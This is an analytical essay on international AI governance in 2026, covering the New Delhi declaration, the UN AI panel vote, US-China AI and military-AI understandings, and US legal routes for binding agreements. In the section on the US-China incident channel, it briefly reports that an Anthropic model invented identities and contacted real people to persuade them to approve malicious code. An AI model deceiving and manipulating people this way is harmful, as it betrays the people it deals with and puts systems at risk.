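The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit, which was due on a Friday and came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune. Most observers had expected another American refusal. Kratsios had just told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and Common Dreams had reported that the United States would apparently not be among the endorsing countries.

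An American official could endorse the declaration without retracting anything in Kratsios's speech, because it carries the lowest level of obligation and does not contain the word "governance". Governments "take note of" a charter, a set of guiding principles and several platforms, all of them voluntary. On security, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation, which is close to what the White House had asked for in its AI Action Plan. They do not mention the UN panel or dialogue.

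The United States was also promoting its AI exports at the summit. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), officials presented the rejection of global governance as part of "the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Much of the declaration is about spreading AI to countries that lack it. Refusing to endorse that aim would have been inconsistent with promoting American AI to the dozens of potential customers at the summit.

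The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on February 10, before the summit opened, already contains the sovereignty clause and all the voluntary wording, so the clause was not a last-minute concession to Kratsios. That draft and the February 13 version in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) differ from the adopted text only in small corrections of grammar and spelling. Whatever delayed publication from Friday to Saturday did not change the substance. India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that Friday that there was "huge consensus" on the text and that he was only trying to maximize the number of endorsements.

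However, the February 10 draft is labeled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. American diplomats could have asked for the clause at that stage, and so could Chinese or Indian diplomats, whose governments regularly invoke sovereignty in talks about technology.

Reports of how many countries endorsed the declaration range from 86 to 91, partly because the list kept growing and partly because some reporters counted organizations as countries. On February 21, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gave a total of 88 countries and international organizations. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) broke the same total down into 86 countries and two organizations, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

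Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 endorsements from 89 countries, the EU and the UN agency. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted all 91 as nations, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU but left out the UN agency. A list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026) has 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Colombia appears only on the foreign ministry's list, which has 92 endorsements from 90 countries and both organizations.

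### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly decides by majority vote and no member has a veto, so an objecting government can't block a decision that the majority supports. It can still refuse to let a text pass by consensus, which puts its opposition on record without penalty.

The United States did not call for a vote in August 2025 when the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and the AI resolution passed by consensus. The same morning, the United States did call for a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost by 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

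Iraq's delegate raised sovereignty in that debate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. He listed it among the principles that should guide AI governance and asked that developing countries participate fully in shaping the rules. He added that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. The resulting bodies were weak by design, and even the panel's annual report must be "non-prescriptive". Concern for sovereignty may well have helped keep them weak, but many delegations shared that concern.

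The American position hardened within a month, when Kratsios gave his first Security Council speech. CSIS dates the speech to the day before the Dialogue's formal launch. When the Secretary-General's nominees for the panel came before the General Assembly on February 12, 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote.

The United States representative said that she spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and objected strongly to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The General Assembly appointed all 40 experts to three-year terms anyway, by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

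Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine for an unrelated reason. Its delegate supported the panel but suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest, saying the nominee had close ties to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The speakers for Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that anyone had called a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

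The margin slightly overstates the panel's support, since 72 of the 193 members did not vote, but the American objection had no visible effect on the result. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Secretary-General Guterres called the appointment "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". Nine days later, the United States and Paraguay both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Opposing the panel and endorsing the declaration are consistent if the two countries objected to UN institutions, even modest ones, but not to joint statements.

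Even with that objection, American officials did not stay away. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms". The following month the United States took part at working level in the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva. Brookings reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

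CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the dialogue, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia who chaired the meeting then wrote an 18-page summary. A chairs' summary requires much less agreement from delegations than a negotiated declaration, so the United States could attend without accepting or rejecting a common position.

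That will be harder at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, where the new chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities for AI governance. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the chairs. Participants in a Brookings forum pointed out that the Dialogue's current mandate ends with this meeting. Governments would have to authorize a third, which would give American diplomats another chance to object.

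### What weakened the safety language

The summits' language on severe danger was most detailed in Seoul in May 2024 and had almost disappeared by Paris nine months later. The timing is weaker evidence that American pressure caused the change than it seems, although Trump returned to office between the two summits.

At Bletchley, governments expected to hold "future international AI Safety Summits", but the declaration leaders adopted in Seoul refers to the French event as "the upcoming AI Action Summit". The French government had therefore dropped "safety" from the title eight months before Trump's inauguration. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment in French AI, and his organizers planned sessions on jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. The United States refused to sign the resulting statement, so its weak safety language can't have been part of a deal for an American signature,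 though French negotiators may have softened some passages in the hope of getting one.

The host's influence is just as clear in the New Delhi declaration. Indian officials arranged it under seven "Chakras", opened it with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare of all, and devoted most of it to access, skills and growth. These had been India's priorities long before the Trump administration took an interest in the summit.

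Many other governments shared these objections. The organizers of the Geneva meeting collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first. The number of countries endorsing the summit texts also rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, and most of the newcomers have no frontier developer and care more about getting computing power. The Center on International Cooperation argues that at the UN, the inclusiveness that gives a forum its legitimacy also makes it harder to agree on substance.

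The Bletchley signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and they agreed on the word "catastrophic", so the range of countries involved can't be the whole explanation either.

Commercial interests also favour voluntary commitments. *Fortune* described the New Delhi week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and a phrase like "industry-led voluntary measures" suits AI companies. For the United States, though, this motive is very hard to separate from the appeal to sovereignty, because an administration would ask for the same declaration whether it wanted to sell American AI abroad or to keep the UN away from American developers. The trade outlet MeriTalk read the American signature as part of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation, which would serve both aims.

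The United States probably had the most influence through objections that the host anticipated, which leave little evidence. Vaishnaw wanted as many endorsements as possible, and everyone knew after Paris that Washington was willing to stay out. He could remove whatever the Americans were likely to reject before they saw the text, without waiting for a demand, and do the same for China and Russia. The final list of endorsements includes the United States, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and Israel, which suggests that somebody removed such language thoroughly.

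All four texts were voluntary, so no government lost a legal protection when the word "catastrophic" disappeared. Opponents of global governance also can't claim to have stopped a transfer of power at the summits, since nobody had proposed one in these texts. The practical loss was that later summits did not finish what ministers in Seoul had set out to do, which was to define when a model becomes too dangerous to release or develop without safeguards.

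The UN vote shows the effect of American opposition more clearly than any of the declarations do. The United States openly objected on sovereignty grounds and pressed the matter to a vote, and the Assembly appointed the panel anyway. The leaders who called for controls on frontier AI in September 2026 also went ahead without the United States. American opposition evidently doesn't prevent other governments from discussing severe risks or setting up bodies to study them. But the results then lack the support of the country where most frontier developers are based, and a summit host who badly wants that country's signature will write the text to accommodate its objections.

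The drafts before the "revised" New Delhi draft of February 10 would be the most useful evidence. If the sovereignty clause is missing from the first draft and appears after American comments, there is a strong case that the United States applied direct pressure. If Indian officials wrote it into the first draft, the United States endorsed a position its host already held.

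## What governments that reject global governance have still agreed to

On September 25, 2026, three days after President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, his administration announced that it would hold talks with China on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. It had already built a technology coalition, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and offered to use AI to help enforce a weapons treaty. These arrangements are a useful check on the speeches because they show which commitments American officials will accept. China made the September arrangement with only one other country, although its diplomats want AI rules to come from a forum open to every state.

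### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared the agreement on September 20, during talks on trade and AI at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Trump and Xi Jinping approved the agreement during Xi's state visit later that week.

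Each government then published its own account. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covers AI in three sentences, as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House passage is just as short and nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue that would next meet "by" November, while the Chinese ministry wrote that they "agree on the establishment" of one that would next meet "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, and said both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout.

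The choice of name could affect which accidents governments report through the incident channel. Although Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could claim that the system involved was not superintelligent. That excuse would be harder to make under the Chinese wording.

Both texts omit almost everything else the channel would need to work. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but "prompt" could mean an hour or a week. Public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

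The incidents of 2026 show how hard it is to define a serious incident. American officials might regard the Hugging Face hack as a domestic matter, and the victim of the Australian intrusion was in neither the United States nor China. In a third incident, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Chinese officials would probably have liked to hear about all three, but American officials had no obvious reason to tell them. The hacking incident that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June is an even harder case, because the US government would have been alerting the country it linked to the attack.

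Some press coverage compared the US-China channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet governments created the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Their agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end, but did not require either government to send a message. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The US-China channel has no comparable technical specifications and does not define incidents that would require notification.

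Who answers a crisis line matters as much as its purpose. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the Chinese ministry lists that promise separately from the AI channel. An AI agent that broke into a military network could plausibly trigger both procedures or neither.

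### The November meeting

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be more substantial than exchanging views, since a test that one country's laboratories find useful may well work in the other's. Each government would still decide whether to run the test and how to respond to a bad result.

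Trump and Xi met on November 19 on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. At the summit that day, Trump again opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked for US-China coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

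It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November, or whether the two governments count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. A separate session would matter because presidents can't settle staffing and alert thresholds in one conversation. An earlier US-China dialogue on AI, under President Biden, met only once before he left office, in Geneva in May 2024.

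The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Their other business includes an unfinished tariff deal and new American restrictions on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) identified as tests of the relationship. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Procedures for the incident channel would fit well in that plan.

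### Human control of weapons

The most substantial outcome of Shenzhen may be an understanding about military AI. Bessent said on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which is a narrower commitment because it covers only major actions. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish might violate the first version but comply with the second.

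*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. An officer could be "involved" by studying the evidence for an hour or by pressing a button within seconds of a machine's recommendation. Neither side could easily check what the other's officers do.

Biden and Xi set a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required no change in US policy, because the Pentagon had already adopted that position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. China's agreement was more notable, since its government had said much less about the subject.

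The Lima statement is not backed by a signed treaty and has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure. Neither government is known to have renounced it, so whether it still stands depends largely on whether the two leaders still affirm it. The Shenzhen understanding covers major military actions, which surely include launching a nuclear weapon. Trump therefore appears to have kept and widened Biden's commitment, though the evidence so far is mainly his Treasury secretary's word.

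The Lima statement is limited evidence about opponents of global governance, because President Biden, who made it, supported international work on AI safety. It does show what China would accept, and Shenzhen suggests that Trump would accept the same terms in a deal with Xi that involved no international body.

### AI to verify the biological weapons ban

Trump's proposal on biological weapons is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with his rhetoric. He condemned globalism in his September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, but in the same speech he promised that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The effort would use "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and he hoped that the UN could play a constructive role.

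The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, and compliance is hard to check because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and the quantities that matter can be small. An AI system might help by searching scientific papers, shipping records and satellite images for patterns that human analysts would miss.

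What a state would have to accept depends on the data the system uses. If the system used only public records and satellite images, each government could run its own version, and no foreigner would need to enter a laboratory. A better system would probably need purchase records, genetic sequences or sensor readings from inside laboratories. States would then reveal about as much secret information as they would under foreign inspection, even if no inspector visited.

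Trump also did not specify who would run the system. Russia would not trust an accusation generated by an American model on American servers. If an international body ran it and the findings carried legal weight, the United States would be letting that body judge compliance, which is close to what Kratsios rejected at the Security Council the following day. Publishing the model and the data would let every government repeat the analysis, but it would also show violators what to hide.

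It is unclear how far the proposal has progressed since. An offer made in one speech is much weaker evidence than an agreement, and the system may have appealed to Trump because it would mostly expose other countries. Even so, he was willing in principle to strengthen a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and to involve the UN.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition that Jacob Helberg designed, is the US administration's model of international cooperation. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Israel, and India joined during the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The United States chose the members, so China cannot vote in the coalition or use it as a platform.

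At the coalition's second summit in Washington in June 2026, Helberg introduced a Declaration on AI Opportunity. According to IANS, he told delegates that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that more than 20 countries supported the initiative, which he described as a pro-innovation approach to regulation.

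Neither official described a duty to report, a common standard or a body to settle disputes. By their account, a member keeps its own laws and regulators and could pass a strict AI law the next day, though this would cause some awkwardness with Washington. That awkwardness may be significant for a country that relies on American chips. The coalition's influence over its members comes from supply, which the United States can use as leverage without a treaty.

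The declaration is still an attempt to influence how other countries regulate. Kratsios says AI rules must be local, yet his government asked more than 20 countries to adopt the same light-handed approach. A German or Korean voter who wants tighter rules might see that as outside pressure. The request is compatible with sovereignty in the legal sense, as is a UN recommendation to regulate more.

### Where the agreements fall on the ladder

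| Arrangement | Participants | Place on the ladder | What each government still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | US and China | Shared statement | What counts as human control |
| Biological weapons verification, proposed 2025 | Potentially every party to the convention | Unsettled; could reach the level of foreign inspection | Depends on the data and on who runs the system |
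| Declaration on AI Opportunity, 2026 | US and more than 20 partners | Shared statement | All its AI laws |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, 2026 | US and China | Below a shared statement, since it need not produce one | Everything |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | US and China | Just below incident notification | Whether to send a warning, and about what |
| Military AI understanding, 2026 | US and China | Shared statement about a limit on use | What "major" and "involved" mean |

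The incident channel is a weaker commitment than it appears. A notification rule would require governments to report incidents, and neither published text does so. The military understanding, by contrast, concerns a serious restriction on armed forces, but its form is no more formal than a summit declaration.

### Universal bodies or constraints

One explanation is that the administration objects to universal bodies but is willing to cooperate in smaller groups. It forced a vote against a UN panel of scientists, then made arrangements with its main rival and with a coalition of friendly countries. Bessent made a similar distinction in November when he said that human control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

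The United States was one of 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and Trump has expressed hope for UN help with biological weapons. The administration therefore seems able to tolerate working with a large group of countries. Its objection is better described as opposition to standing institutions that it does not control and that might gain more authority later.

A less flattering explanation is that the Trump administration has accepted only agreements that constrain nobody. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue with China included no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A dislike of universal bodies can't explain that reluctance, because he was negotiating with one country, so no UN majority could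 have outvoted him and no secretariat stood to gain power.

His government's chip policy supports the same conclusion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The administration supports restrictions on AI when they apply to a rival and Washington can lift them at will.

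The military understanding is the best counterexample, since a real ban on autonomous major operations would bind American commanders. But a 2012 Pentagon directive already called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The understanding would constrain the United States only if it wanted to abandon that policy and felt unable to because of China.

So far the record fits the second explanation somewhat better, although the agreements are only weeks old and first agreements between rivals tend to require little. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to go from setting up a hotline to agreeing on a duty to use it. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort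 to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

Requiring the United States and China to report defined incidents to each other within a fixed time would test whether Trump objects mainly to the UN. The requirement would create no global body and give China no vote over American companies, but neither government would be free to withhold those incidents. If Trump accepted it in Miami or later, that would suggest his objection is mainly to the UN. If he refused it even on equal terms with Xi, changing the forum would not be enough to win him over.

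## How a state can legally bind itself to an AI agreement

An American president can make a promise about AI to another government by treaty, with the approval of Congress, on his own authority, or through a nonbinding commitment. Kratsios argues that Americans should live under rules made by their own representatives. How much say those representatives have depends on the route. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but Congress may only be notified of some other commitments after the president has made them.

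### The four American routes

For an Article II treaty, the president negotiates and signs a text, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify. The House has no vote. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause*, the law professor Michael Ramsey traces the two-thirds rule to a 1780s dispute. Northern states were willing to give up American claims to the Mississippi in exchange for a trade treaty with Spain. Southern states needed the river and, though outnumbered, had enough votes to stop the treaty. The framers kept a supermajority so that one region could not benefit by sacrificing another's interests. A limit on AI training might divide the country similarly, since the burden would fall mainly on the few states that host developers and large data centers.

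A U.S. treaty can cover almost any matter of concern to another country, though it can't override constitutional rights. It binds later presidents under international law. Congress can supersede it in domestic law by passing a later statute, but the United States would then be in breach of the treaty. Between 1980 and 2000 the United States made 375 treaties and 2,744 other binding agreements. Treaties were therefore about 12% of the total, and their share has probably fallen since. Treaties remain common in arms control, human rights, tax and extradition.

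A congressional-executive agreement needs only a majority in each house. Congress approved the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement and US membership in the World Trade Organization this way. More often, Congress authorizes agreements in advance through general legislation and never votes on the text. In February, the State Department (2026) sent Congress a list that includes an agreement with Cameroon on sharing specimens. That agreement relies on existing statutes and took effect a month after signature.

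These agreements can contain whatever Congress has the power to enact. A later president can usually withdraw under the agreement's own terms, but any statute implementing it stays in force until Congress repeals it. American companies could therefore still be bound by a training limit after the United States had withdrawn. Ramsey finds the practice hard to reconcile with the Constitution's original meaning. He considers it too well established in trade to undo, but it is not established for AI.

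A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognize foreign governments, and doesn't need Congress's approval. The Supreme Court has upheld these agreements mainly when they settled financial claims, as the 1981 deal that freed American hostages in Iran did. They generally can't impose new duties on companies, and a later president can end one without asking Congress.

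The limits of the president's power to make sole executive agreements are vague. In 2011 the Obama administration signed an international agreement against counterfeiting and at first said the president could do so on his own authority. After members of Congress objected, officials argued instead that Congress had already approved it implicitly. Presidents often rely on several sources of authority at once, which makes sole executive agreements hard to count.

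A non-binding commitment also needs no approval, and it can cover any subject because it creates no legal duty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one. The law professor Duncan Hollis (2026) notes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that a president can usually end such a commitment immediately and without legal penalty. He counts 88 non-binding commitments among the 311 international deals that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. The AI arrangements that Trump and Xi made in 2026 also appear to be non-binding.

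### What Congress learns about the deals

Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the State Department must tell Congress about international agreements. Since September 2023, the act has also covered non-binding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then checked how well the department was complying.

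According to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the department reported 90 of the 311 deals late, including 30% of binding agreements and 25% of non-binding commitments. Congress learned of one November 2024 agreement about five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed its 120-day deadline for publishing texts roughly half the time.

GAO also criticized the department's legal explanations. Officials generally cited particular statutes, treaties or constitutional powers for binding agreements, but for non-binding commitments they used one blanket statement about the president's authority to represent the nation. A member of Congress would learn almost nothing from that statement about why a president thought he could make a particular AI commitment.

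The act also has a large gap, because it exempts non-binding commitments made under defense or intelligence authorities, as *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, explains. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by three law professors. The AI incident channel with China, which the Treasury secretary negotiated, plausibly counts as a significant commitment that the State Department must report. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI might fall within the exemption, and officials could also argue that it isn't an instrument because it is unwritten.

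Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, thinks reporting has worsened since the audit period ended. Nixon proposes withholding money from any agreement that officials report late, unless Congress votes to release it. She would also make more agreements wait a fixed period after Congress receives them. Anyone who opposes a UN agency because they believe elected representatives should decide has good reason to support both changes.

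### Self-execution, the states and withdrawal

A treaty that binds the United States under international law may have no direct effect in an American court. Texas police did not tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death for murder, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

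In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by the International Court of Justice's judgment or by President Bush's order to comply with it. The United States had agreed in the UN Charter to comply with such judgments, but that commitment was not self-executing, meaning that courts could not enforce it as domestic law until Congress passed a statute. Bush could not make it enforceable on his own, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

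The ruling should reassure people who fear orders from a foreign AI agency. If such an agency ordered an American developer to stop a training run, no American court would have to enforce the order unless a self-executing treaty or a statute required it. The Senate could remove any doubt by declaring, when consenting to the treaty, that it was not self-executing. The United States would still break its commitment to the other parties if it ignored the order.

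Some opponents of treaties worry more about the balance of power between the federal government and the states. In 1916 the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to protect migratory birds. Lower courts had already struck down a federal bird law that was not based on a treaty, and Missouri argued that the law implementing the new treaty also intruded on its authority. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), holding that a valid treaty could support a statute that Congress might not have been able to pass otherwise.

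The justices showed some unease about that rule in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on a romantic rival's car, mailbox and doorknob, and the rival burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, six of them because they read the statute to exclude an ordinary local crime. The other three wanted to narrow *Missouri v. Holland*. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a treaty could not give Congress new legislative powers, and Justice Clarence Thomas argued that treaties could not deal with purely domestic affairs.

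This dispute would matter little for a treaty limiting large training runs. These runs cost many millions of dollars and produce models that serve customers nationwide, so they are interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The dispute would matter more for a treaty on how local police or schools use AI.

The Constitution does not say how the United States can leave a treaty. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice that he was ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the elected branches should settle the question, and a fifth thought the case was premature because Congress had not formally confronted Carter.

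Presidents have since ended treaties alone, and many scholars accept this when the treaty's terms allow it. They disagree more about whether a president may ignore those terms, for instance by immediately leaving an agreement that requires 12 months' notice, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. It is also unclear whether Congress can forbid withdrawal. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Senators could demand a similar law for an AI treaty, but a president might call it unconstitutional, and the courts might again decline to rule.

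### A cap on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agreed to register every training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and ban any above some higher limit, with each government enforcing the rules at home. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that an earlier US federal rule used the 10²⁶ threshold, while the EU's threshold is 10²⁵.

Existing law could probably support the register. The reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order on AI rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Trump revoked the order but not the act. Passing the information to Beijing would be harder, because the act protects confidential business information. The president would have to determine that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national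 defense, and that would be awkward to argue when the information is American companies' secrets and the recipient is China.

Export law gives the US government less authority over AI models than the June 2026 action against Anthropic might suggest. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and on a section of the export regulations. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export at all. The Cato Institute quotes Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who think rules written for discrete transfers of fixed information fit poorly with systems that generate new output on demand.

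Even the broadest reading would not produce a cap, because export controls restrict what reaches foreigners, including those inside the United States. Commerce's order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), so it could disrupt an American laboratory. But a company could train a model of any size with American staff on chips it already owned.

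The main emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has a similar limit. It lets a president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists it among the laws that could support parts of an oversight system. According to a May 2026 analysis in Lawfare, it could be "dismissed fairly easily" as a basis for compulsory vetting of models. Both can be right, because blocking a foreign customer is much closer to the statute's purpose than ordering an American company to submit its model for approval.

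The cap itself would therefore almost certainly need a new statute. The Institute for Law & AI reached that conclusion in 2024 about any thorough system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would require reporting from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as well as independent verification, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Those provisions would strengthen the register but would not limit the size of a run.

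Washington's current framework for reviewing models would also fit badly with the agreement. It relies on classified tests of what a model can do, which China could not use to check American compliance. Both sides can at least count arithmetic operations the same way. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that because the framework is unpublished, outsiders don't know whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the two countries could not exchange models for testing until Washington changed it.

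The November 2026 election makes it easier, though still not easy, to find the votes in Congress for an AI agreement. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, counting two senators who caucus with them. If all 100 senators voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so at least 11 of the 44 Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough.

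| Route | Votes needed from January 2027 | What it could do for the cap | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators if all vote, including at least 11 Republicans | Bind the United States abroad; enforcement at home would still need a statute | Give notice under the treaty's terms |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A House majority and usually 60 senators, including at least 4 Republicans | Approve the agreement and enact the cap in one bill | Give notice, though the statute would remain |
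| Sole executive agreement | None | Exchange some information the government can already collect | End it alone, after any notice period |
| Non-binding commitment | None | Announce a shared limit and ask companies to respect it | Stop at once |

Since the cap needs a statute in any case, a treaty would require the votes of seven more Republicans and a bill as well. A joint resolution is simpler and has a good precedent. Congress used one to approve the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, which ran for five years. But senators guard their treaty power, and some would object to using a joint resolution for a major security commitment. Foreign governments may also trust a promise more when two-thirds of the Senate supports it.

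None of the four routes works without the president. Congress can't negotiate an agreement for him, and he can refuse to ratify a treaty even after the Senate consents. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. The election has therefore helped a future president who wants a cap more than it has improved the chance of a cap before January 2029.

### The Council of Europe treaty

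The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Signing alone did not oblige it to follow the treaty's rules. A country that has signed but not ratified a treaty has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end that duty by announcing that it does not intend to join.

The exclusions for defense and national security make this treaty unusually easy for a country with frontier developers to accept. A government that uses the national security exemption must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. But the US government cited national security when it acted against Anthropic's models, and it could argue that similar decisions fall outside the treaty.

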